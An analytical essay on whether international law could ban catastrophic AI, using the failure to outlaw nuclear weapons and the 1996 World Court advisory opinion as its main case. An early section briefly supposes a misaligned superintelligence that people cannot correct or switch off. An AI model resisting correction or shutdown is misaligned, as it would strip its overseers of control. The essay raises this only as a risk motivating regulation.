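# What the failure to outlaw nuclear weapons teaches about international legal limits on catastrophic AI

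## How international law comes to forbid something

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most other governments have said for decades that these weapons should be illegal, and in 2017 many of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the "prohibition treaty"), which bans the weapons outright for any state that joins. None of the nine has joined. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 governments working under the treaty agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund for the purpose. Five of the nine have promised, in an older treaty, to negotiate disarmament, but no general rule that binds the nine forbids them to keep their arsenals. Only North Korea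 is under a legal order to disarm, which came from the UN Security Council, where five of the other eight have a veto.

Some people now want international law to limit catastrophic AI, meaning AI whose development or use carries a real risk of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Eighty years of majority opinion have not made nuclear weapons illegal for the states that have them, which raises the question of whether, and how, a law against catastrophic AI could do better.

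### Catastrophic AI and its makers

Proposed bans usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. One worry is that people could lose control of such a system. Developers do not write an AI system's goals by hand. They train the system, largely by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and they have no reliable way to check what aims the training produced. Slightly wrong aims are a nuisance as long as people can correct the system or switch it off, but they may be unable to do either if it can out-plan them. A simpler worry is that someone could use a very capable system, even an obedient one, to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid.

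Researchers dispute how likely any of this is, and many find the loss-of-control story speculative. Even so, in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) had already compared AI scientists to the physicists of the 1940s, because in both cases the people closest to the work called loudest for international rules. He named weaponised and uncontainable AI as the most obvious candidates for prohibition.

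Private companies build the leading AI systems, and most of these companies are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba). But international law mostly places duties on states. As Chesterman explains, a state is not directly responsible for what a private company does, though it may be responsible for its own failure to guard against harm to other countries. Unlike a ban on nuclear weapons, which restricts what governments themselves do, a ban on catastrophic AI would therefore commit governments to controlling companies on their soil.

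### Having, using, handling

A law can forbid having a thing, forbid using it, or merely regulate how people handle it. People arguing about nuclear weapons often fail to distinguish among the three.

Some treaties ban a weapon itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, and the prohibition treaty forbids its parties to develop or possess them. A ban on use alone would leave existing warheads in place. Similarly, the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, but governments went on stockpiling them for most of the century. Other laws restrict conduct without banning any object or its use altogether. Test-ban treaties limit explosions, and humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought and protects civilians, limits how armies may use any weapon, whether or not a treaty names it.

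Showing that international law forbids one activity involving a weapon, such as testing it, does little to show that it forbids another, such as using it. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice (the Court), the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that the treaties on acquiring, possessing and testing nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban on their use but did not amount to one.

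For AI, the corresponding measures would be a ban on building superintelligence, a ban on particular uses (such as letting a machine decide to launch missiles), and restrictions such as compulsory safety testing or a duty of due diligence, which requires states to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm. Anyone whose main fear is loss of control has a reason to care most about development. Unlike a stored warhead, which does little until someone fires it, a badly trained superintelligence might be dangerous while still in the laboratory, before anyone puts it to use.

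### Treaties bind the states that join

The straightforward way to forbid something is a treaty, a written agreement between states. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If 190 states ratified a ban on superintelligence but the United States and China did not join, those two countries' obligations would not change. Arms treaties also commonly let a party leave after giving notice.

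Anyone drafting a treaty therefore faces a trade-off between strength and membership. Chesterman observes that stricter laws would have fewer adherents, and stronger institutions fewer members. On that view, this weakness of international law is "a feature, not a bug". That seems right for postal rates or shipping lanes, where a treaty still achieves most of its purpose even if some countries don't join. It is less reassuring when one country outside the treaty could do irreversible harm to everyone inside it.

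### Customary law and the states that object

Customary law can also bind a state that has signed no treaty on the subject. Its rules are binding because states generally follow them and believe they are legally required to. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the standard method for finding such rules in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018).

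The method requires separate evidence of two things. The first is a general practice, meaning one that is widespread, representative and consistent. The second is that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this has not become a legal rule because nobody thinks the law demands it. The Commission calls a conviction that something ought to be illegal "mere aspiration" if there is no practice behind it.

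A customary prohibition depends almost entirely on *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, because the practice consists of not doing something and inaction doesn't show why a state held back. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments may have refrained because they thought the law forbade it, because they feared retaliation, or because they never found a use worth the consequences. Only restraint for the first reason helps to create a legal rule.

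According to the United Nations commentary, a state that keeps a treaty promise because it made the promise does not thereby show that it accepts a customary rule. The many states that forgo nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are therefore weaker evidence of a customary ban than their number suggests. The commentary also says that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, and can help a customary rule develop, but no resolution creates one by itself, and votes against or abstentions count against reading a resolution as law. A Japanese resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons, for example, did not make any weapon illegal, although the Assembly adopted it on 3 December 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択*, 2026).

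It also matters which states take part in the practice. The commentary treats it as indispensable to look at "specially affected States", those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. One could hardly settle a rule on navigation, for example, without looking at what coastal states do. The nuclear-armed states are natural candidates for nuclear weapons, as the United States and China are for advanced AI. But the commentary also warns that the term does not refer to power, which leaves room for states without nuclear weapons or advanced AI to argue that they qualify too. A country downwind of a nuclear test is specially affected, and if an AI catastrophe would reach every country, every country has some claim to the label.

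No minimum period is required for a customary rule to form, although the International Law Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom". A customary rule on AI need not take a century, but states would have to start behaving as though it existed.

Even when a rule forms, a state can stay outside it as a persistent objector. To do so, the state must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states, and keep objecting afterwards. The commentary gives the example of the territorial sea. As a rule allowing twelve miles emerged, some states that preferred three, four or six miles opposed it, partly to stop the rule and partly so that nobody could enforce it against them.

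Those two aims can have different results. A lone persistent objector exempts only itself, and the rule still binds every other state. If a significant number of states object, the rule lacks general acceptance and doesn't form at all. An exemption from a customary ban on catastrophic AI would be easy to get. Any such ban would still be at the earliest stage of formation, so a government would only have to object publicly now and maintain that objection.

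### What states may do when no rule forbids it

If no treaty or custom covers an act, is it lawful, or does a state need permission? The classic answer comes from a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* in the Aegean and cut it in two, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule entitling it to try a foreigner for an act on a French ship on the high seas. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

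In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, agreed with Turkey. The judges reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will, expressed in conventions or in generally accepted usages. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed," they concluded. Lawyers have since inferred a broad presumption that states may do whatever no rule forbids.

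The *Lotus* is a limited precedent. It concerned criminal jurisdiction, and the president's casting vote decided it after the bench split evenly. The judgment also contains an opposite presumption, that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule allows it, which would matter for sending inspectors into a foreign data centre. Still, the broad presumption has lasted, and Chesterman applies it to AI: international law generally does not prohibit what states do unless they have consented to the prohibition. Whoever says that building a dangerous system is already illegal therefore has to prove it. The ordinary remedy is a treaty, which states used when they disliked the result in the *Lotus*. Since the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may prosecute after such a collision.

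### Rules that allow no exceptions

A small class of rules, called peremptory norms or *jus cogens*, binds even states that reject them. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) define one as a norm that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation, and that only a later norm of the same rank can modify. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, and a state cannot exempt itself from the norm by persistently objecting to it.

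A norm can become peremptory only if it is already part of general international law and "a very large and representative majority" of states then accepts its special status as well. Campaigners against a catastrophic technology will naturally turn to peremptory norms, which look like a way around the holdouts, but they must first show that an ordinary customary ban exists. Acceptance need not be unanimous, so nine objectors would not block a peremptory ban by their number alone, though nine objectors together with their allies might.

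The International Law Commission's non-exhaustive list of peremptory norms has eight entries: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, plus the right of self-determination and the basic rules of humanitarian law. The list names no weapon or technology. One could argue from the humanitarian law entry that some nuclear attacks would violate a peremptory norm because of whom they would kill. The entry offers a much weaker basis for objecting to merely possessing nuclear weapons, or to training an AI model in peacetime.

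### What the Court and the Security Council can do

The International Court of Justice can become involved in two ways. One is a contested case, in which one state sues another and the judgment is final and binds both. According to the Court's public guide, the defendant must have consented by a special agreement to bring the dispute, by a clause in one of more than 300 treaties, or by a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, which may exclude whole categories of dispute. Companies cannot be parties, so a country that feared an American or Chinese AI laboratory would have to sue the United States or China, find a basis of consent, and then identify a rule that the government itself had broken.

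The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without a defendant, so no state has to consent. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly or the Security Council may ask it any legal question. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so a majority there can ask about the conduct of the most powerful states over their objections. The opinion is not binding, but it carries authority as a statement of the law, and the body that asked for it decides what to do with it.

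The Security Council is the main body that can bind states against their will. UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions, so the Council could order North Korea in 2006 to give up its nuclear weapons. But under Article 27 any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto a decision on substance. These are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, so the Council has no realistic way to forbid them the weapons it can forbid to others. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could likewise veto any limits the Council tried to place on their AI.

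The veto can also block enforcement of the Court's judgments. If the losing state defies a judgment, the winning state may ask the Council to enforce it, but Wiheba (2024) points out in *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court* that the Council has never used this power. When Nicaragua tried after its 1986 victory over the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution calling for compliance. Wiheba adds that states comply with most of the Court's decisions anyway. A judgment is therefore still worth having, though it is least useful against a permanent member determined to defy it.

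### The nuclear record in six dates

- January 1946: the General Assembly, in its first resolution, creates a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons, as Chesterman recounts.
- July 1968: the Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature.
- July 1996: the Court delivers its advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons.
- April 2014: the Marshall Islands files claims at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states.
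- July 2017: 122 states vote to adopt the prohibition treaty, eight months after the UN committee vote that a campaigning doctors' movement describes in IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026).
- December 2026: governments agree under the prohibition treaty to aid communities that nuclear testing harmed, and Arete News reports the nuclear powers still outside.

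## The 1996 World Court opinion: why catastrophic harm did not amount to a ban

The idea of asking the International Court of Justice about nuclear weapons came from campaigning lawyers and doctors. In 1992 the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms and several allied groups launched the World Court Project to get the Court to declare any threat or use of the weapons illegal. Private groups can't request an advisory opinion, so they needed a UN body to ask for one.

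They first succeeded at the World Health Organization, the UN's health agency, whose assembly asked the Court in May 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including the agency's own constitution. The Court turned the request down because a specialised agency may ask only about legal questions that arise within its own activities. The agency deals with the health effects of nuclear explosions, but those effects are the same whether or not an explosion is legal, so the question of legality fell outside its activities.

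The General Assembly has much wider powers. Indonesia, acting for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, introduced a draft request there in November 1993, dropped it ten days later without explanation, and brought it back the next year. On 15 December 1994 the Assembly adopted it as resolution 49/75 K, which asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The vote was 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, so the states that opposed the request or abstained outnumbered those that supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no, and China did not vote.

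Twenty-eight states sent written statements, and twenty-two spoke at hearings in The Hague in the autumn of 1995. Japan's delegation included the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several governments urged the Court to use its discretion to decline the request, arguing that the question was vague, that an answer might upset disarmament talks, and that the Court would be making law instead of finding it. The Court voted thirteen to one to answer. In paragraph 18 of the opinion, the judges wrote that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate". In paragraph 19, they warned that it might still be unable to give a complete answer.

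### Permitted, or merely not prohibited?

The Assembly had asked whether the use of nuclear weapons was permitted under international law. Some governments objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that a state needs a rule allowing it to use them. They cited the *Lotus* judgment, in which the court declined to presume restrictions on states, and the Court's remark in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. Others replied that the *Lotus* case had little to do with nuclear war and that the 1986 remark concerned possessing arms rather than using them.

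In paragraph 22, the International Court of Justice avoided the dispute over which side had the burden of proof. Because the nuclear-weapon states that appeared before it had accepted, or at least not denied, that humanitarian law limited what they could do, the judges concluded that the burden had no particular significance. But if neither side proves its case and the court cannot reach an answer, the outcome depends on which side had the burden, and the judges found themselves in that position in paragraph 97.

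The judges looked for a rule prohibiting nuclear weapons. In paragraph 52, they found that no rule specifically authorises these weapons, but that no weapon needs authorisation, because states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them.

### Life, genocide and the environment

Opponents of nuclear weapons began with broad rules that don't mention them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty, forbids the arbitrary taking of life. Other states answered that the treaty was meant for peacetime. The Court held in paragraphs 24 and 25 that the right to life continues in war, but that the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. The right therefore gave the opponents no independent argument, because a nuclear strike would violate it only if the strike also violated the law of war.

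The genocide argument failed because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Some states argued that anyone who used a nuclear weapon knowing its effects must intend the destruction it caused. In paragraph 26 the judges said only that intent would depend on the circumstances of each case. Judge Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone objected that the Court could not calmly accept the deaths of millions of civilians and find no genocide merely because the attacker had not shown an intent to kill so many. His complaint is understandable, but the treaty's definition supports the majority. The ban on genocide covers a state that sets out to destroy a people, but may not cover one that kills as many people in pursuit of another aim.

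The Court did not find a ban in environmental law either, although that law covers unintended harm. It accepted in paragraph 29 that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. This finding was significant because the duty is not confined to weapons or war. But the judges did not believe that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence. Instead, a state must weigh environmental damage as one factor in deciding whether an attack is necessary and proportionate (paragraphs 30 to 33). A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions flatly prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The Court called this a powerful constraint, but only on the states that had subscribed to it.

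### The danger, and who measures it

In paragraph 35, the judges wrote that nobody can confine the damage from nuclear weapons to one place or one period, and that the weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". They added that radiation could cause genetic defects and illness in future generations. In the next paragraph, the Court called it "imperative" to take these characteristics into account when applying the law.

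The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other but preserves their right to defend themselves against armed attack, and it does not name any weapons. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 42 of its opinion that proportionality might not exclude nuclear weapons in every case, since even an extremely destructive response can be proportionate if the attack is grave enough.

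Some states argued that a nuclear response could never pass this test, because any nuclear exchange would very probably escalate. The Court might have built a rule on this argument from catastrophic risk, but it would have had to estimate how likely escalation was and decide how large a chance of general devastation a state may take in defending itself. In paragraph 43 it declined to "embark upon the quantification of such risks" and did not examine whether small, precise nuclear weapons could reduce them. It said only that states "believing they can exercise a nuclear response" should bear the risks in mind. That leaves the estimate to governments with a strong interest in finding the risk acceptable.

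The judges treated threats in the same conditional way. They held in paragraph 47 that a threat to use force is illegal if the use would be illegal. Possessing nuclear weapons is not automatically a threat, even though deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. Whether deterrence breaks the Charter depends on what the state is prepared to do (paragraph 48). The legality of deterrence therefore depended on the legality of use, which the Court never fully settled.

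### No treaty and no custom

The Court first looked for a specific ban in treaties. Several states argued that old prohibitions on poison and poisonous gas covered nuclear weapons because radiation poisons people. The Court replied in paragraphs 55 and 56 that states had understood these rules to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had not treated them as covering nuclear weapons. In paragraph 57 it added that states normally outlaw weapons of mass destruction by name, as they did with biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

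The treaties on nuclear weapons only foreshadowed a general ban, and those that dealt directly with use contained evidence against one. Under a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, all five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against the treaty's members. Four of them attached exceptions. France, for example, reserved its full right of self-defence. The Court noted in paragraphs 59 and 62 that none of the treaty's members objected. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, asked why African states would have taken considerable trouble to conclude their own nuclear-free-zone treaty in April 1996 if customary law already made every zone nuclear-free.

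Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that half a century without nuclear war was evidence of a customary ban on their use. The nuclear-armed states replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the circumstances for doing so had fortunately never arisen. The judges wrote in paragraph 67 that states were "profoundly divided" over what the restraint meant, so the court could not treat it as evidence that states believed themselves legally bound.

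Opponents of nuclear weapons also relied on General Assembly resolutions. In 1961 the Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the Charter and a crime against mankind, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and many similar resolutions followed. Several of these had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and the judges found in paragraph 71 that the resolutions fell short of establishing a shared legal belief. In paragraph 72, they also inferred that the Assembly itself had seen no specific ban in 1961, because it had argued from general principles of humanitarian law when it could simply have cited such a ban if one had existed.

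The yearly resolutions did show that a very large part of the world wanted a ban. But according to paragraph 73, the conflict between a "nascent" legal belief and a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" kept a customary rule from forming.

Judge Shi Jiuyong of China, who voted with the majority throughout, thought his colleagues had given deterrence too much weight. In his declaration he called it a policy of certain states that the law ought to regulate, and warned against making the law fit the policy. The states that practised deterrence or relied on it for protection were powerful, he wrote, but they were a small part of a community of more than 185 legally equal members. Schwebel, by contrast, emphasized their power. He wrote that the opposition came from the five permanent members of the Security Council and their allies, with much of the world's military and economic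 power, rather than from a lone objector. To him, repeating a resolution over such opposition was "a mark of ineffectuality".

Shi's principle is attractive, since it seems perverse that states can prevent a rule by continuing the conduct it would forbid. But the world's practice on nuclear weapons is hard to describe without including the countries that have them.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana made a subtler objection to the majority's reasoning. He argued that if opposition from the nuclear powers had stopped a ban from forming after 1945, opposition from other states had also stopped any permission from forming. The law therefore remained as it was when the nuclear age began, and the question was whether it already forbade a state to produce the effects of nuclear weapons. To answer that, the majority had to turn to the older principles of the law of war rather than count votes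 in the General Assembly.

### What the law of war could prove

The principles of humanitarian law gave opponents of nuclear weapons a stronger argument than the treaties or custom had. The International Court of Justice set out two of these principles in paragraph 78 of its opinion. States must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets. They must also not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The judges also cited the Martens Clause, first adopted in 1899, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case.

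The basic rules of humanitarian law bind every state, whether or not it has ratified the treaties that contain them (paragraph 79). Most of these rules are older than nuclear weapons, but the Court wrote that humanitarian law applies to weapons of the past, present and future (paragraph 86). The United States, Russia and Britain had all agreed in their pleadings that it governed nuclear weapons. The most durable part of the opinion may be this principle that existing law applies to new technology.

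Deciding what the principles required was much harder. Britain argued that the legality of a nuclear strike depended on the circumstances, because a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill few civilians. Other states replied that nobody could confine blast, heat and radiation to a lawful target.

The Court endorsed neither position. Defenders of limited use had not specified the circumstances that would justify it, or shown that a small strike would not tend to escalate into a large one (paragraph 94). The judges found that nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but they did not have enough basis to conclude "with certainty" that every use would violate it (paragraph 95).

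The individual opinions show the dispute more clearly. Schwebel could not accept that destroying cities and killing millions could be lawful. But he thought a nuclear depth charge might lawfully sink a submarine that was about to launch nuclear missiles, since it would cause no immediate civilian casualties and release much less radiation than the missiles would. He placed a strike on an army in a desert somewhere between these two cases. Shahabuddeen reported the opposing argument that even an attack on a lone submarine would release radiation and could start a chain of events ending in human extinction, and he found the evidence for safe exceptions less than satisfactory.

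The judges disagreed partly about physics and strategy, and partly about what a state has to prove. If a weapon is illegal only when it can never be used lawfully, Judge Schwebel's example of a nuclear strike on a submarine at sea is enough to defeat a total ban. But the example settles very little if the state using the weapon must show that the strike will stay contained, because the danger is that the strike will lead to escalation.

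### The state-survival clause

After its "scarcely reconcilable" finding, the majority went on in paragraph 96 to consider "the fundamental right of every State to survival". It also mentioned the policy of deterrence, to which an "appreciable section" of the international community had adhered, and the exceptions that nuclear powers had attached to their promises. In paragraph 97, the Court concluded that it could not say definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake.

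This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. Lawyers traditionally separate whether a state may fight from how it may fight. A country defending itself against invasion may use force, but it may not massacre prisoners. The judges applied this separation in paragraph 42, where they required even proportionate self-defence to comply with humanitarian law. Yet in paragraph 97 they apparently left it uncertain whether a state had to comply if its self-defence was desperate enough. Judge Guillaume of France noted that no state at the hearings had raised the relationship between the two bodies of law, and that all had argued as if the two were independent.

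A serious argument supports the clause. Britain's Attorney-General told the Court that if a sufficiently heavy attack deprived the victim of its only effective means of defence, the result would be "an aggressor's charter". Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany reasoned that humanitarian law and self-defence had equal rank and that no rule determined which should prevail. He suggested that no legal system can demand the suicide of one of its own subjects. He would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort, within what he called an extremely narrow margin.

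President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, whose vote carried the clause, gave the best reason for doubting this. A state that uses nuclear weapons to save itself may endanger everyone else, so he thought it would be "quite foolhardy" to put a state's survival above mankind's. The analogy with suicide leaves out those other people, and a person's right to self-defence doesn't ordinarily include a right to kill large numbers of bystanders.

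The judges also did not say who decides that a state's survival is at stake, or whether an ally's survival counts, though Fleischhauer assumed that it did. Koroma feared that every government would judge for itself. Even so, the survival clause is narrower than what the nuclear powers had asked for. They had reserved the right to use the weapons to protect their "vital security interests", which can be threatened without endangering a state's survival.

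### A duty to negotiate

The Court then addressed an issue the Assembly had not raised. In paragraph 98, the judges wrote that continuing disagreement over weapons this deadly was bound to damage international law, and that the long-promised remedy was complete nuclear disarmament. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties to pursue negotiations in good faith towards such disarmament.

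The International Court of Justice read the promise to negotiate in good faith as requiring more than an honest effort. Paragraph 99 of its opinion describes an obligation to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through those negotiations. The final holding accordingly refers to a duty both to pursue and to "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to disarmament.

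The judges could not agree on whether using nuclear weapons is always illegal, but all fourteen found a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. They differed over whom that duty bound. The Court noted in paragraph 100 that it formally concerned the 182 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bedjaoui thought that it had become customary law and was owed to the whole world. Schwebel answered that if the duty bound only the treaty's parties, the finding stated the obvious, and if it bound anyone else, nobody had argued for it or tested it. The difference mattered for India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons or the capacity to build them and had never joined the treaty. Guillaume and several other judges also worried that the Court had gone beyond the question it was asked.

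### How the judges voted

Paragraph 105 contains the formal conclusions. Only fourteen judges took part instead of the usual fifteen, which made a tie possible.

| Part | Finding | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Court will answer the request | 13–1 | Oda |
| 2A | No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous | – |
| 2B | No comprehensive and universal rule prohibits it as such | 11–3 | Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma |
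| 2C | Nuclear force that violates the Charter's ban on force and fails the conditions for self-defence is unlawful | Unanimous | – |
| 2D | Any threat or use should comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous | – |
| 2E | Threat or use would generally violate the law of war, but the Court cannot decide the case of a state whose survival is at stake | 7–7, carried by the President's casting vote | Schwebel, Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma, Higgins |
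| 2F | States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous | – |

The seven judges who voted against 2E had very different reasons, so the tie does not show that the court was evenly divided over nuclear weapons. Three thought the paragraph was too permissive. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka held that existing law prohibited the use of nuclear weapons absolutely, "in all circumstances and without reservation". Koroma agreed that any use would be unlawful and would have struck out the word "generally". Shahabuddeen argued that a state needs authorisation for an act with such enormous consequences for the world, and that none existed.

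Three others objected from the opposite direction. Guillaume wanted the Court to recognise openly that deterrence in defence of a state's vital interests is legal. Schwebel thought that the threat of nuclear weapons on the eve of the 1991 Gulf War had been both lawful and desirable. That January James Baker, the American Secretary of State, had warned Iraq of vengeance if it used chemical or biological weapons. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the reply might be nuclear, although President Bush had decided that it would not be. Iraq did not use them, and its deputy prime minister later told the UN's chief weapons inspector that the warning was the reason, though the inspector cautioned that this might be an excuse for losing the war. Judge Rosalyn Higgins of Britain, who had joined the majority in finding no general ban, complained in her dissent that the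 Court had announced what would "generally" follow without first systematically applying humanitarian law to possible uses of nuclear weapons.

Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan, who belonged to neither group, thought the Court should never have taken the case, which he called "a caricature of the advisory procedure". In his view, the Assembly had no practical dispute to settle and only wanted the Court to endorse what its majority already believed. The equivocation in 2E confirmed his opinion that the Court would have been wiser to say nothing.

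The seven judges in favour were hardly more united. Fleischhauer accepted nuclear weapons as a last resort, while Judge Géza Herczegh of Hungary wrote that humanitarian law prohibited them without exception. Judge Raymond Ranjeva of Madagascar would have voted for the first sentence of 2E and abstained on the second if the rules had allowed it, but the Court put both sentences to a single vote. Of the judges who voted against, Koroma and Shahabuddeen accepted the first sentence apart from the word "generally", and Schwebel found it imprecise but "not unreasonable". Ten judges therefore accepted, at least with qualifications, that nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but the casting vote was needed to adopt the two sentences together.

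### Did the Court refuse to answer?

Lawyers call a court's finding that the law supplies no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Most legal theorists disapprove of it. Schwebel called the second sentence of 2E "an astounding conclusion" because it meant that the Court had no opinion on the greatest question about force in the modern age. He pointed out that the drafters of the Statute of the Court's predecessor had allowed judges to apply "general principles of law" so that they could still decide a case when treaties and custom had gaps. Shahabuddeen objected that the Court had left open the main question it had to decide, since almost any plausible defence of using nuclear weapons would involve an extreme threat to a state.

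Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia wrote the best defence of leaving the question open. He argued that a court settling a dispute between two parties must give them a result, but a court giving advice is describing the law, and an accurate description will include any gaps. The same governments that urged the Court to be courageous had also told it not to legislate. Vereshchetin doubted that a rule judges had merely deduced would carry much authority when states disagreed so fundamentally about its subject. Both sides quoted Hersch Lauterpacht, the leading writer on international courts. Schwebel cited Lauterpacht's view that self-defence is subject to legal judgment like anything else, and Vereshchetin cited his remark that apparent indecision may be better than "a deceptive clarity".

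Vereshchetin's defence justifies the finding in 2B. States had made no general treaty against the weapons and openly disagreed about customary law, and the Court said so. His defence is less convincing for the survival clause. The Court had already identified rules that bind everyone in every conflict, whatever the weapon. Whether a particular strike would break them depends on what the strike would do, and it is not obvious why the attacker's desperation should make that unknowable. The judges also attributed their uncertainty to "the elements of fact" at their disposal, although they had declined in paragraph 43 to examine the facts about escalation and small nuclear weapons. The uncertainty in paragraph 97 therefore came partly from the law and partly from the Court's decision not to examine those facts.

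The judges also disagreed about what the missing answer meant, because the Court had never settled the burden of proof. Guillaume reasoned that where the law gives no guidance "States remain free to act as they intend", so the clause implicitly made nuclear deterrence legal. Bedjaoui rejected this reading. He wrote that the *Lotus* judges had worked in an age with few international institutions, and that the present Court had given neither a green light nor a red one. The text supports either reading, and governments later mostly chose the one that suited their interests.

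### Why the scale of the danger was not enough

Shahabuddeen made the most direct argument that using nuclear weapons is illegal because of the catastrophe it could cause. He reasoned that international law exists for states, and states consist of people. "A world without people is a world without States," he wrote, and therefore a world without international law. In his view, a legal system must at least assume that humanity will continue, so it cannot allow states to end humanity.

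The majority accepted that nuclear weapons were catastrophically dangerous, and described the danger in stronger terms than most governments would. It considered that danger when applying rules that states had already accepted, such as proportionality and the protection of civilians, but did not treat it as a source of new rules. Those general principles led the judges to find the weapons generally unlawful, but not completely banned. To decide whether a complete ban existed, they looked at what states had signed, practised and believed, and found that the nuclear powers and their allies refused to agree to one.

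Vereshchetin compared the total prohibition to an unfinished building. He wrote that the materials were all there, but a sizeable number of the builders were unwilling, and the Court could not finish it for them. Fourteen judges examined a weapon they believed could destroy civilisation, and most of them still asked whether states had consented to a ban. Anyone who argues that a technology such as AI is already illegal because of the harm it could do faces the same difficulty.

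## How nuclear powers answered the opinion, and the attempt to sue them

Britain answered eight days after the opinion. On 16 July, David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, replied in writing to two MPs who had asked about it, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. Davis called the opinion "long and complex" and said the government was still studying it. But he did not believe that it raised "any new factors affecting the fundamentals" of British and NATO defence policy, including nuclear deterrence. Ministers were evidently confident, before they had finished studying the opinion, that it would not oblige them to change that policy.

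### Both sides claim the opinion

Lawyers who had argued the American case before the Court also thought their government could keep its nuclear policy unchanged. In *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, John McNeill (1997), a senior lawyer at the US Defense Department writing in a personal capacity, found the opinion "not inconsistent with US and NATO nuclear doctrine or deployments". McNeill died in October 1996 before finishing the appraisal, and Ronald Neubauer of the US Navy completed it.

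The Court had found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of war. McNeill and Neubauer took "generally" to mean "in most circumstances" and did not dispute the finding, since weapons this destructive could only rarely satisfy the rules that protect civilians. They were more concerned about the survival clause, which they thought was vague and narrower than the American position that legality depends on the target and circumstances of each strike.

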